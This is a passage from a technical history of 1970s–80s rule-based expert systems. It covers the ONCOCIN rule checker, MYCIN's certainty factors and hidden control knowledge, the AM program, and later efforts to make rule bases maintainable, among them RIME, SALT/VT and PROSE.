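| No | Yes | Yes | 80 | No fault |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 667 and 67 | Redundancy |
| No | Yes | No | 76 (default) | No fault |
| Yes | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| No | No | Yes | 82 | No fault |
| Yes | No | Yes | 600 and 69 | Conflict |
| No | No | No | 76 (default) | No fault |
| Yes | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Half the combinations had a fault, and all the faulty ones concerned patients whose blood counts called for a lower dose. For the other patients, Rule 76 supplied a default dose whenever no ordinary rule applied. Rules 600 and 69 conflicted in a way that could have affected treatment. Rule 600 gave the previous dose or 250 milligrams per square metre, whichever was lower, while Rule 69 also reduced the dose to account for the blood counts.

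Suwa and colleagues ran the program repeatedly while building ONCOCIN. It identified missing rules the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, most of them because a rule had the wrong context. The team did not report how many faults it found in the whole rule base, so we can't tell whether the cytoxan rules were typical.

A specialist still had to interpret the findings, because only a conflict was always an error. Redundant rules did no harm in ONCOCIN, which used only the first rule that succeeded, until somebody changed one of the pair and forgot the other. In a system that added up evidence, redundant rules would count the same evidence twice. Some apparent gaps were combinations that could never occur, such as the pregnant men and alcoholic infants that Suwa and colleagues mentioned in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, the 1984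 version of their paper. Even a false alarm could be useful. When the program proposed a rule for one meaningless combination, the team realised that several separate yes-or-no facts were alternative values of a single fact.

*Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later program, CHECK, that also looked for unnecessary conditions and for circular chains, in which a rule's conclusion leads back to its own condition.

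A table like ONCOCIN's would expose the clash between the full-cabinet and heavy-disk rules, because one row would cover a Model H disk and a full cabinet. But it can't show that the rules are right. When the ONCOCIN checker found a gap, it displayed a draft rule with the conditions filled in and the dose left blank. If the specialist typed in a dangerous dose, the table would be complete and free of conflict. The checker also built its tables only from conditions that existing rules used. If the right dose depended on kidney function but no rule mentioned it, the table would have no column for it and would show no gap.

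*Expert System Verification and Validation* treats checks for consistency and completeness as part of verification, or "building the system right". A system can pass these checks and still do the wrong job. R1's handling of incomplete orders, for instance, need not have involved any conflict or gap in its rules, because the mistake was in what DEC had asked for.

### Rules that carry degrees of belief

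ONCOCIN treated every fact as definitely true or false. MYCIN weighed evidence with numbers called certainty factors and combined the conclusions of several rules, so it rarely had to choose between them. But the rules could still interfere with one another, because the right certainty factor for one rule often depends on the conclusions already drawn from the others.

In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (1986, reissued online in 2013), Heckerman and Horvitz separated two properties that earlier writers had treated as one. A rule base has syntactic modularity if a programmer can add or delete a rule without rewriting the others. It has semantic modularity if the other rules also remain as valid as they were before the change. Davis and King's observation that rules never call each other establishes only syntactic modularity.

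For a certainty factor, semantic modularity means that a piece of evidence must change belief by the same amount whatever else is known. If CF(H, E, e) is the certainty factor that evidence E gives to hypothesis H when e is already known, then CF(H, E, e) must equal CF(H, E, ∅), where ∅ means no earlier evidence. Heckerman and Horvitz showed that this holds only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

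Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* (posted in 2016 but written much earlier) uses news reports of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster to show what happens when rules rely on evidence that isn't independent. In its imagined example, several news outlets report that thousands of people have died. Suppose that one rule gives this claim a certainty factor of 0.5 based on a radio report, and another gives it 0.5 based on a television report. The model combines two positive factors x and y into x + y − xy, which here gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. That is reasonable if the two stations found out separately. If both were repeating the same telephone interview, the second report adds nothing and the figure should stay at 0.5, but the model still gives 0.75.

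Heckerman also showed how to translate these numbers into probabilities. A factor of 0.5 corresponds to evidence that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so it doubles the odds. If someone at first thought the claim 20% likely (odds of 1 to 4), one report should raise that to 33% (odds of 1 to 2). A second, independent report doubles the odds again and brings the probability to 50%, but a second report from the same interview should leave it at 33%. Neither rule is wrong by itself, but when both are in the rule base, the system counts the same interview twice and reaches 50%.

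Two possible causes of the same event create a worse problem. In another of Heckerman's examples, a rule infers a burglary from the sound of a burglar alarm, with a factor of 0.99. Someone then adds two sensible rules. One infers an earthquake from a radio newscast, with a factor of 0.9998, and the other infers from an earthquake that the alarm has sounded, with a factor of 0.95. The model multiplies positive factors along a chain, so the newscast alone now supports a burglary with a factor of about 0.94. But the earthquake would explain the alarm and make a burglary less likely.

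Heckerman considered repairing this with a rule that treats an earthquake as evidence against a burglary. But the rule would lower belief in a burglary even when nobody has reported an alarm, and in that case an earthquake has no bearing on burglary. An accurate set of rules needs a separate rule for almost every combination of observations. In *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), Heckerman and Horvitz pointed out that the number of rules can therefore grow exponentially with the number of clues, as it can with the exceptions for disks.

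The assumption can fail even when the evidence has no shared source or competing causes. In the same paper, Heckerman and Horvitz described three jars of jelly beans. The first holds one white bean and one black, the second two white, and the third two black. Someone picks a jar at random, draws a bean, puts it back and draws again. If the first bean is black, the chance that this is the mixed jar remains one in three. If the first bean is white and the second black, it must be the mixed jar. A rule that concludes "mixed jar" from a black bean therefore needs a factor of 0 when the black bean comes first and 1 when it follows a white one. The same failure can occur whenever several pieces of evidence bear on three or more hypotheses of which exactly one is true, as is common in diagnosis.

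Horvitz and Heckerman, in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty* (posted online in 2014), found that INTERNIST-1 relied on the same assumption as MYCIN. INTERNIST-1 was a program for diagnosis in internal medicine that scored diseases partly by adding up numbers from 0 to 5. MYCIN's builders had acknowledged that many of its rules were not modular in this sense. MYCIN still matched Stanford's specialists in the comparison on difficult cases, so a system with this flaw could still give good advice. But the comparison did not test how well the program would work after new rules were added.

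Heckerman and Horvitz thought that rules without degrees of belief were modular unless they contradicted each other. Their example was that parallel lines do not intersect, which remains true whatever rules anyone adds. The general rule for disks sounds certain too, but it describes what to do when there is no special reason to do otherwise, and every new exception reduces the cases in which it should apply. Many of R1's rules were of this kind, so Heckerman and Horvitz's claim offers little reassurance about programs like R1.

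Belief networks were proposed as an alternative to rules with certainty factors. They link each event to its direct causes and store its probability for every combination of those causes. For example, the probability of an alarm depends jointly on burglary and earthquake. Adding a new cause still means revising existing probabilities, but only for the events it directly affects. If the neighbour who telephoned about the alarm might be playing an April Fools' joke, the expert needs to revise only the probability of the telephone call. An event with many causes can still require a great many probabilities.

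### Hidden interactions in conventional programs

A defender of rules can reply that conventional programs have hidden interactions too. A procedure that changes a shared variable can disrupt every other procedure that reads it. A programmer who writes the disk task as a series of tests faces the same four combinations, because they come from the task and not the programming language. If the program tests for a full cabinet first and then ignores the model, a heavy disk ends up in the second cabinet without its rails.

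Rules do make this mistake easier to overlook. To add the heavy-disk exception to a procedure written as a series of tests, the programmer has to decide whether the new test goes before or after the test for a full cabinet, which is a natural moment to ask what should happen when both apply. Someone adding a rule doesn't have to make this decision or even read the full-cabinet rule. The interpreter will select between the two rules later by recency, position in a file or whatever other policy it follows. Being able to add a rule without touching the others was supposed to be the method's great advantage, but it also removes an occasion to check them.

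The resulting errors may also be harder to notice. A rule acts only when its conditions hold, which is why Davis and King expected a rule system to keep behaving reasonably after losing a rule. But when two rules match and the interpreter chooses the wrong one, that rule's conditions hold too, so the result looks plausible. A diagram that leaves out a set of rails may therefore reach the technician who has to install the disk, whereas a crash would be noticed at once.

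Davis and King compared rules with conventional programs through argument and small examples, so their work can't show whether rule systems had more harmful interactions than conventional programs of similar size. They did point out that rules have a simple, fixed format, which lets another program read them and search for contradictions. ONCOCIN's checker relied on this format to determine from a rule's text when it would apply, without running the system on patient cases. This is much harder to do for a procedure full of loops and calls to other procedures.

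## Problem-solving strategy hidden inside the rules

A program like ONCOCIN's checker can determine from a rule's text when the rule will apply, but not why its author chose those conditions or put them in that order. William Clancey, a member of the Stanford group, ran into this problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Some conditions expressed medical knowledge while others controlled the order of MYCIN's questions, and a reader could not tell them apart.

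### Teaching from MYCIN's rules

MYCIN's builders had meant its explanations to educate users and its rules to be usable outside consultations, so Clancey built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used the rules in dialogues with students. Clancey (1983) recalled in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that his group saw building it as ordinary engineering, because MYCIN could already answer questions about its reasoning. They were surprised by how little those answers helped students.

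In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether a patient called J. Smith was a compromised host, meaning someone with weak defences against infection. The user asked why three times in a row. MYCIN first answered that a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed, and then that a patient who is not immunosuppressed is definitely not receiving corticosteroids (drugs that weaken the immune system). Its third answer was Rule 543, which links corticosteroids to three organisms that may cause meningitis.

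These answers correctly trace the path from the question to the goal. They don't explain why steroids make those three organisms more likely, or why MYCIN established that the infection was meningitis before checking whether it was bacterial. Davis, who wrote the explanation facility, had already pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer other kinds of "why". A doctor treating a patient may be able to supply the missing medical knowledge, but a student can't, and also has to learn how to approach the next patient without the program.

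### Rule 543, condition by condition

In slightly simpler words, Rule 543 ran:

- IF the infection that needs treatment is meningitis,
- and there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism,
- and the infection is bacterial,
- and the patient is receiving corticosteroids,
- THEN the organism may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

The numbers are certainty factors. "Circumstantial" means that the evidence comes from the patient's history and condition, not from laboratory observation of the organism.

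Clancey called the condition about corticosteroids the key factor in the rule. It rests on the domain knowledge that steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.

The other three conditions limit the rule to the cases it was written for, which is also domain knowledge. But their order determines what MYCIN does first, because it tests them in sequence. To test the first condition, whether the patient has meningitis, MYCIN tries every rule that bears on what infection the patient has. To test the condition about bacteria, it tries every rule about the kind of meningitis. MYCIN therefore works from the general diagnosis to the specific one before it considers the patient's drugs.

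The order of the rule's conditions doesn't affect its medical truth. If the corticosteroid condition came first, MYCIN would reach the same conclusion about every patient, but it could prompt the user about steroids before establishing whether the patient had meningitis. The decision to establish the kind of infection first is control knowledge, and it is recorded only in the order of the conditions.

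According to Clancey, certainty factors in rules of this kind generally combined how likely an organism was with how important it was to consider that organism when choosing treatment. Suppose a maintainer looked up how often *E. coli* causes meningitis in patients on steroids and changed the rule's certainty factor of 0.4 to match. The new figure might be better supported by statistics, but it could remove a precaution the expert had intended.

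### The plan that no rule stated

Clancey worked out MYCIN's overall strategy by tracing how its rules led to one another. He started from Rule 92, the top rule in every consultation. Its conditions were to gather information about the patient's cultures and current treatment, determine whether the organisms growing in the cultures needed treatment, and consider circumstantial evidence for other organisms. Its action was to determine the best therapy. Although Rule 92 was written as an IF-THEN statement, its conditions were the steps of a procedure.

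He then listed the goals that followed from Rule 92 in the order in which the interpreter finished with them. Without two repeated questions, the list was:

1. Is there an infection?
2. Is it bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood), cystitis (an infected bladder) or meningitis?
3. Are any of the cultures contaminated?
4. Do any good cultures show significant growth?
5. Which organism is it?
6. If the patient has meningitis, is it bacterial?
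7. Which other bacteria should the treatment cover, on circumstantial evidence?

The plan is sensible, and Clancey thought students could learn from it, though it was not a complete model of how doctors think. But nobody had written it down in the rule base. For example, MYCIN considered contamination before significant growth only because at least one rule about significant growth had a condition about contamination. A maintainer who rewrote such rules without that condition could change the order of the consultation without knowing there was an order to preserve.

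### An age condition before a question about alcoholism

Rule 535 began with the same three conditions as Rule 543. It then checked that the patient was over 17 and, after that, was an alcoholic. It concluded that the organism might be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

The age condition is there to prevent a silly question. If the patient is six, MYCIN stops at that condition and never asks whether the child is an alcoholic. If the two conditions were swapped, the rule would still reach the same conclusion for every patient, but MYCIN would ask that question about a six-year-old. Clancey called this kind of condition a screening clause.

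The age condition rests on a social assumption that people of 17 and under are not alcoholics. A reader who doesn't know this could take the condition for a medical claim that alcoholism leads to these infections only in adults. Clancey noted that some relations of this kind were not true by definition and ought to carry a certainty factor. As written, the rule does not apply to a 16-year-old who drinks heavily.

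MYCIN had no consistent place for such assumptions. Some were conditions inside medical rules, and others were separate rules, such as one that a patient who has had no surgery has had no heart surgery. The two rules that linked J. Smith's general defences to his use of steroids were also of this second kind, and they let MYCIN use the answer to a broader question to rule out steroids.

Other conditions looked like screening clauses but were medically essential. One rule treated a petechial rash (tiny spots of bleeding under the skin) as evidence of the bacterium *Neisseria* unless the patient had leukaemia, which can cause the same rash. Both kinds of condition had the same form, but deleting them would have had very different effects.

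| Condition | Purpose | Likely result of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is receiving corticosteroids (Rule 543) | States the evidence | MYCIN suspects the three organisms in every patient who meets the other conditions |
| The infection is meningitis (Rules 543 and 535) | Limits the rule and makes MYCIN settle the kind of infection first | The rule applies to other infections, and some questions may come too early |
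| The patient is over 17 (Rule 535) | Prevents a needless question | MYCIN asks whether children are alcoholics |
| The patient does not have leukaemia (rash rule) | Excludes another cause of the rash | MYCIN mistakes a sign of leukaemia for a sign of *Neisseria* |

### The order in which people typed the rules

A rule's author usually chose the order of its conditions, even if they didn't record why, but the order of the rules themselves was accidental. When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them by number, which was the order in which people had entered them. It would ask about alcoholism before steroids only because it reached Rule 535 before Rule 543. *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) called this order "completely arbitrary".

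MYCIN's questions could come in a strange order. In one example, it asked in turn about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection caught in hospital, inflammation of the throat, ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns. There was no line of reasoning behind these questions for a student to follow, because MYCIN was working through a list. A doctor, by contrast, forms a few hypotheses and chooses questions that would help to confirm them.

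A maintainer who wanted to reorganise the rule base would have had a similar problem, because some of the ordering was deliberate and some was accidental, and the rule base contained no record of which was which.

Davis and King had said that order hardly matters with backward chaining like MYCIN's. They were mostly right about conclusions, because MYCIN tried every relevant rule and its formula for combining positive certainty factors gives the same result in any order. But Clancey's examples show that order greatly affected the questions MYCIN asked, and so mattered to anyone trying to learn from them.

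### When a rule is correct only at the right time

Robert Kowalski, a pioneer of logic programming, stated the general point in *Algorithm = Logic + Control* (1979). He divided an algorithm into logic, the knowledge used to solve the problem, and control, the strategy for using that knowledge. If a programmer keeps the two separate, the logic alone determines what the answers mean, and the control affects only how efficiently the program finds them. For instance, switching from running the rules forwards from the facts to running them backwards from a goal changes only the control. A person can then check whether each statement is true without considering when the program will use it.

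Rule 535 mixes the two components but does little harm to the logic. A specialist can still judge whether it is true, and only the questions depend on the order of its conditions. Rule 86 is a harder case. It concerned aerobicity, which is whether an organism can grow in the presence of oxygen:

- IF the aerobicity of the organism is not known,
- and the laboratory took the culture more than two days ago,
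- THEN there is evidence that the organism is an obligate aerobe (0.5) or facultative (0.5), two kinds that can grow with oxygen.

This is odd as a statement about bacteria, because it treats ignorance as evidence, and it makes sense only as a last resort. According to Clancey, the underlying principle was that if nothing is growing in the culture, the organism may be slow-growing. MYCIN's interpreter had a special procedure for rules whose conclusion also appeared among their conditions. It tried all the ordinary rules about aerobicity and set their result aside before trying Rule 86. "Not known" therefore meant that every other rule had failed to reach a conclusion.

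If the interpreter had tried Rule 86 first, no other rule would yet have established any organism's aerobicity, so Rule 86 would have applied to every culture more than two days old. The same text would often have led to unjustified conclusions. A specialist who checks the rule therefore has to know how the interpreter works, and a programmer who copies it into a system with a different interpreter may get different results.

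Rule 86 also depends on rules that it doesn't mention. If somebody adds an ordinary rule that gives weak evidence about aerobicity in some cases, Rule 86 stops applying in those cases because the aerobicity is no longer unknown.

In Kowalski's terms, Rule 86 contains no statement of logic that a reader can check separately from control, because a change in control changes the answer. But as Clancey pointed out, without this mechanism the rule would have needed a long list of conditions to exclude every case that another rule covered. Its authors avoided writing that list by relying on the interpreter to run the rule at the right moment.

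### Four layers of knowledge and the tetracycline rule

Clancey separated the knowledge behind a rule into four layers. For the steroids rule they were:

- Strategy: when working out what may be wrong, consider factors that broaden the range of possible diagnoses.
- Structure: taking steroids is one way of becoming a compromised host, and in bacterial meningitis a compromised host suggests unusual organisms.
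- Inference rule: steroids suggest gram-negative rods, a class of bacteria that includes the three organisms in Rule 543.
- Support: steroids impair the immune response, which lets bacteria normally found in the body cause an infection.

MYCIN stored only the inference rule and whatever strategy and structure were implicit in the order of the rule's conditions. The rule base did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

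The structural layer connects the general strategy to the particular disease. "Consider the unusual causes" is useful advice for many diseases, but a program can follow it only if the causes of the current disease are classified as common or unusual. Without that classification, somebody has to rewrite the strategy for each disease in terms of particular organisms, and the general principle is no longer explicit.

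Clancey used a simpler rule to show what the support layer adds. MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under eight, because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. The rule contained only the age and the prohibition, not the reason.

MYCIN could apply the rule without the reason behind it, but a person needs the reason to know when to break the rule. If a child has an infection that may be fatal, a drug that works may be worth using even if it stains the child's teeth. The rule is also hard to modify sensibly without the reason. Someone who adds a related antibiotic has to know whether it also binds to growing bone. Someone who wants to change the age limit has to know that it is based on the growth of bones and teeth and not on, for example, the size of the dose. The age condition in Rule 535 looks similar, but changing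 it would not put a child's teeth at risk.

Clancey did not think the experts had been careless in leaving out such reasons. The steps between tetracycline and stained teeth are the same for every child, so going through them each time would waste effort. There is also no obvious place to stop, since a full explanation of how the drug binds to bone soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. He suggested explaining a rule only as far as an idea the reader already understands, in this case that a drug should not cause undesirable changes to the body.

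To test this approach, his group wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It described each rule in terms of the stages of an infection: the organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For Rule 535, it explained that alcoholism can let organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. This is good evidence that maintainers could have had useful explanations alongside the rules, at least for a small group of rules about one disease.

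Clancey considered rewriting the rules at this deeper level and found that it would often have made diagnosis worse. Doctors usually cannot observe how an organism entered the body, so they decide what the organism is and then infer its route. A rule that goes straight from steroids to *E. coli* is therefore a good rule for diagnosis, but MYCIN had nowhere to record the reason for it.

### A program whose published rules were not its code

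People studying MYCIN could at least read the rules it used. The published description of AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s to discover concepts in elementary mathematics, was harder to rely on. AM used a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose topics, run small experiments and propose definitions, and one of its best-known results was the idea of prime numbers. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued in their paper *AM* that the program's performance was impressive but its techniques were obscure, which made it a poor basis for further research.

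The 1990 reprint of their paper opens with a broader complaint about artificial intelligence. A researcher builds a complex program and publishes a "theory" of how it works, but the theory may not match the program in detail, and the researcher may play down or even conceal any mismatch. Readers then accept the theory because the program works.

Lenat agreed with their general argument and conceded most of the details. His thesis had listed 242 rules, but by his own count the program contained about 150, some of them very large, because he had coded rules that worked together as single blocks. Some of the published rules had conditions that began "After trying to...", which a program can't check by looking up a fact about mathematics. AM handled these by running a task's rules in order, then running them all again with a record of what it had already tried. These conditions, like the one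 in Rule 86, depended on the interpreter's timing.

Lenat maintained that he had described AM's control structure correctly. He said the complicated part was the rules, which he had not described in enough detail. One rule existed mainly to keep the program working on the same topic. AM therefore had a simple interpreter and kept some of its strategy in the rules, as MYCIN did. The published versions left out much of how those rules worked.

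*Heuristic Rules* (1976), a chapter of Lenat's thesis, did warn readers that the appendix gave the heuristics in condensed form and in English. Condensing rules for publication is normal, and Clancey simplified MYCIN's rules in the same way and said so, but it becomes a problem when readers have to judge from the condensed version why a program works.

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) was the more formal reply, published in the same journal issue as Ritchie and Hanna's criticism. Lenat and Brown still credited AM's heuristics, but they also stressed how it represented concepts as short LISP programs. AM made discoveries by altering these programs and testing the results. Lenat and Brown said they came to understand better why AM had succeeded only while trying to make programs discover new heuristics, as its successor, Eurisko, was meant to do. Lenat, AM's author,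 therefore did not have a full explanation of its success when he first published it.

In October 1987 Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done follow-up studies of what caused its successes and failures. Such a study would require changing the program and observing the effect, which a reader who had only the English rules could not do.

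### Good advice from rules that outsiders could not follow

One objection to Clancey's analysis is that MYCIN worked. Its recommendations compared well with those of Stanford's specialists, although it contained no explicit strategy and no reasons for its rules. Clancey accepted this. If the purpose of a rule base is to give good advice, it may not matter that a student can't learn from it.

MYCIN could do well without an explicit strategy because it searched exhaustively, so a poor search order led to some unnecessary questions but seldom changed the diagnosis. This was practical for a program of MYCIN's size, especially because few of its rules were relevant to any one goal. It would be less practical for a program with many more possible questions, or for a doctor with little time.

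The same tolerance let the rules become vague without any loss of performance. MYCIN's developers first used "significance" for a single idea, but it came to cover both evidence that the patient had an infection and evidence that a culture was not contaminated. A developer who wanted a finding to influence the treatment could link it to "significance" and get the right result. A comparison of treatments could not have revealed this vagueness, because the specialists were judging only MYCIN's recommendations.

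Good output is therefore poor evidence of intelligible rules, and vice versa. In routine cases only the output matters, but the reasons behind the rules become important when a case falls outside their assumptions. Clancey's example was an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught this infection by visiting the San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds had carried the organism to the coast. A doctor who knew how the infection spread could make sense of patients who had never been to the valley, while a program that had only a rule about travel could not.

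The reasons for rules also matter when someone other than their author has to change them. Clancey's 1981 report said that people who had not written MYCIN's rules found them difficult to modify. When his group later reorganised the rules for a new program, NEOMYCIN, they had to consult the original authors for many hours to work out what the conditions and rules were for. One rule was a table that turned the amount of protein in the spinal fluid, divided into five ranges, into certainty factors for four types of meningitis. The expert could summarise it in one sentence by saying that low protein suggested a virus and high protein suggested bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. Clancey thought that a doctor new to MYCIN would need this kind of explanation before changing any of the numbers.

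This evidence is limited because Clancey did not measure how long ordinary changes took or how often they went wrong, and reorganising a whole rule base is harder than correcting one rule. MYCIN's developers could correct individual rules quickly, but partly because they remembered why they had written them that way, while a new maintainer had only the text. DEC's engineers were in a similar position when they took over R1, though they also had to learn its programming language.

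Clancey wanted authors to record the purpose of each rule and condition as they wrote it. He admitted that this would make building a system more work, because experts would have to classify their knowledge as well as state it. He expected many of them to need considerable help.

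## Attempts to make large rule bases easier to change

In about August 1986, a programmer at the Space Telescope Science Institute in Baltimore took over the rule base of Transformation, a program that converted astronomers' requests for Hubble Space Telescope observations into the detailed parameters that the scheduling software needed. Its author had written it in OPS5, the language of R1, and had maintained it for its first eight months in operation. The new maintainer had done little work on it before. Clancey had been concerned about maintainers in this position.

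Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, explained why the system was difficult to maintain. The system's author had divided the rules among seven goals, such as merging exposures, and kept the rules for each goal or subgoal in one file. A maintainer adding a rule about merging exposures could therefore copy from several examples in the same file, and had fewer rules to search when exposures merged wrongly. But the files did not show what else a new rule might affect later in the run.

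Lindenmayer and her colleagues proposed drawing a network of the rules. One rule in Transformation recorded that two exposures might be merged. Another deleted that record if the first exposure was an acquisition, which is used to find the target. The network would link these two rules because one creates a record that the other deletes. If a maintainer added another rule that deleted such records, the network would list all the rules that read them, since any of those might no longer run. The maintainer could then check only the listed rules.

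The network also gave a measure of how entangled a rule base was. The measure is the number of links divided by n², the maximum possible for n rules. For example, 100 rules with 300 links would score 0.03. A score of 1 would mean that any rule could interfere with any other.

This method finds rules that a change might affect without showing which ones it will harm, and Lindenmayer and colleagues had not yet built the program to carry it out. They gave no figures for how long changes took or how often those changes caused faults. Their account is therefore much less detailed than DEC's, but it shows that a rule base could puzzle a new maintainer within a year of going into use, even when its author had sorted the rules by purpose.

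### Rules about which rules to use

OPS5 programmers could choose between two methods of conflict resolution but could not write their own. Randall Davis had already tried to make this part of a rule system easier to change by writing meta-rules, which are rules about which rules to use. He developed them in TEIRESIAS, a program that helped people build rule bases like MYCIN's.

Davis (1980), in *Meta-Rules*, worried that a hundred or more rules might be relevant to the same goal, too many for the interpreter to try. He divided the interpreter's work into three steps: retrieving the relevant rules, refining the list, and carrying out one or more of the remaining rules. In the second step, meta-rules could remove rules from the list or reorder them. The same interpreter applied both the meta-rules and the medical rules.

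Rule 535, for instance, needed an age condition to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. A hypothetical meta-rule could prevent the question instead: IF the patient is 17 or under, THEN do not use rules with a condition about alcoholism. The author could then remove the age condition from Rule 535, and a maintainer who disagreed with the assumption that children are not alcoholics would find it in one place. Because Davis's meta-rules could select rules by their content instead of by name, this one would also cover any rule with such a condition added later.

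Davis wrote only about a dozen meta-rules. MYCIN was still small enough to try every relevant rule, and he had no results from a system large enough to need meta-rules. He admitted that the mechanism had "somewhat the character of a solution looking for a problem". He also thought that rules were poorly suited to expressing larger and more complex strategies. Meta-rules also make maintenance harder, because someone who wants to know why a medical rule didn't run has to check whether a meta-rule removed it.

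Clancey's group reorganised MYCIN's rules for a program called NEOMYCIN, in which strategy played a much larger part. Its meta-rules mentioned no particular diseases and described general ways to approach a diagnosis, such as asking a question that would separate two competing kinds of explanation. A separate store held the medical knowledge, such as which diseases were varieties of others. An expert could add a disease by describing it there, and the existing strategy would determine when to consider it. To change the order of the consultation, a programmer edited the strategy instead of searching through the conditions of medical rules.

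*Evaluation Issues for Problem Solving Methods* (Menzies, 1998), a critical review of research on separating strategy from domain knowledge, cited one measurement of the effect. After Clancey analysed 176 of MYCIN's rules in this way, he could produce a new set in which 80% of the rules had a single condition. That is a large simplification, since a rule such as Rule 543 had four. But the figure doesn't measure how long people took to change the rules or the mistakes they made.

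### RIME and the rewriting of XCON

DEC had a harder problem than Clancey because it had to reorganise thousands of rules while its factories depended on them. Yen and colleagues traced much of the difficulty of maintaining XCON and similar programs to rules whose functions nobody had specified. A maintainer could read what such a rule did without being able to tell its purpose.

RIME, DEC's new rule language, gave each rule a more definite place. It treated configuration as a search through problem spaces. A problem space consists of the situations that can arise in one part of a task and the steps, called operators, that lead from one situation to another. For example, placing modules in backplanes could be a problem space, and placing a particular module could be an operator in it. The rules were mainly about which operator to choose. To make a change, a maintainer answered a few questions,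 and RIME's editor could generate a complex rule ready to run. DEC also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range.

In *RIME*, Bachant (1988) described the language as a step towards a tool that would acquire configuration knowledge automatically, but she thought it was too early to design that tool. DEC's staff understood XCON's task well enough for the program to perform well every day, but not well enough to specify what such a tool should ask. XCON had been in use for eight years by then, so a rule base could evidently do a job well for a long time before its builders could describe the job completely.

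When Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME in 1987, DEC was still writing XCON's successor, so they had no years of maintaining the finished program to draw on and could judge only its potential to be easier to maintain. One of them, Bachant, worked on RIME. A rule base may also look easier to change simply because it is new, and R1 had been easy to extend just after its 1980 rewrite. Menzies called RIME a landmark system but wrote in 1998 that nobody had evaluated it experimentally.

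Yen and colleagues tried a related fix in their language CLASP. A CLASP rule named only the operation to carry out, such as displaying a car's status, while separate methods specified how to do it in different circumstances. A maintainer could find all the methods for an operation in one place. Yen and colleagues demonstrated the benefits on a simple example, not on a system of XCON's size.

### Elevator design with a fixed strategy

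The builders of VT, a program that designed elevators, understood their task well enough to choose a problem-solving strategy before they collected most of the knowledge. *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models* (Birmingham and Klinker, 1993) describes this strategy, called propose-and-revise. The program proposes a value for one part of the design at a time, checks it against the constraints and revises earlier decisions when it finds a violation. To collect the knowledge, the builders used SALT, a tool that questioned an expert and wrote the rules itself.

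Because SALT already contained this strategy, the expert had to supply only three kinds of knowledge:

- a procedure for obtaining a value;
- a constraint on a value;
- a fix to try when the design violates a constraint.

One entry concerned the car jamb return, the strip of wall beside an elevator's door. If the door opened from the centre, the strip's width was half the difference between the widths of the platform and the opening, so a 70-inch platform and a 42-inch opening gave a 14-inch strip. A separate line in the entry gave the reason, which was that such doors look best when centred on the platform. Clancey had wanted authors to record reasons like this. A maintainer who read it would know that the formula was a matter of appearance and that changing it would not make the elevator unsafe.

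SALT linked the entries in a network and prompted the expert for anything missing, such as a procedure for a value or a fix for a constraint. If two formulas each depended on the other's result, SALT detected the loop and prompted the expert for a reasonable starting value. It also prompted for help when two procedures supplied the same value. These checks resemble those of ONCOCIN's checker, but SALT could make them while the expert was still there to answer. It then translated the entries into OPS5, so the expert could change the design knowledge without writing the conditions that controlled when a rule ran.

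SALT generated 2,130 of VT's 3,062 rules, or about 70%, which shows that the method worked on a rule base half the size of XCON's. SALT did not generate the other 932, and Birmingham and Klinker noted that knowledge engineers had to extend a program by hand wherever such a tool could not be used.

A fixed strategy can also be the wrong one. In a project called Sisyphus-II, several research groups tried to reproduce VT from a common specification. Menzies reported that Zdrahal and Motta tested their version on 25 permitted combinations of speed and capacity, and that it failed to configure an elevator for 13. They blamed the propose-and-revise strategy, which repairs each violation as it arises and can miss a solution that at first looks worse. For example, if a car is too heavy for its cable, the program may choose a thicker cable, which needs a larger pulley that doesn't fit. A lighter car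 would have avoided both problems, but the program might never get back to that choice.

These failures show a risk of locking the strategy inside a tool. The expert can no longer damage the strategy by accident, but also can't repair it by correcting a formula or a constraint. The failures are not evidence of how often the original VT failed.

### Describing products instead of writing steps

AT&T's PROSE took a different approach to configuration. Its developers described what made a product valid in a language called C-Classic, and used general inference procedures to derive what followed from the descriptions.

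One type of shelf, for example, had seven slots that could hold either circuit packs for telephone signals or packs that monitored those signals. The knowledge base limited the number of signal packs to seven minus the number of monitoring packs. This limit holds at any stage of the work, so an engineer could check it without knowing when PROSE would use it, as Kowalski had recommended for knowledge of this kind. PROSE could use the same statement to generate a configuration from a few requirements or to check a customer's list of parts. R1 had no such check on a finished configuration.

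To make a change, a developer edited the product's description, often with a product expert present to review it. C-Classic flagged many contradictions when the developer compiled the new description, and testing exposed others. Wright and colleagues reported that engineering and business experts could understand the descriptions with a little help, and that the consistency checks made the knowledge easier to maintain.

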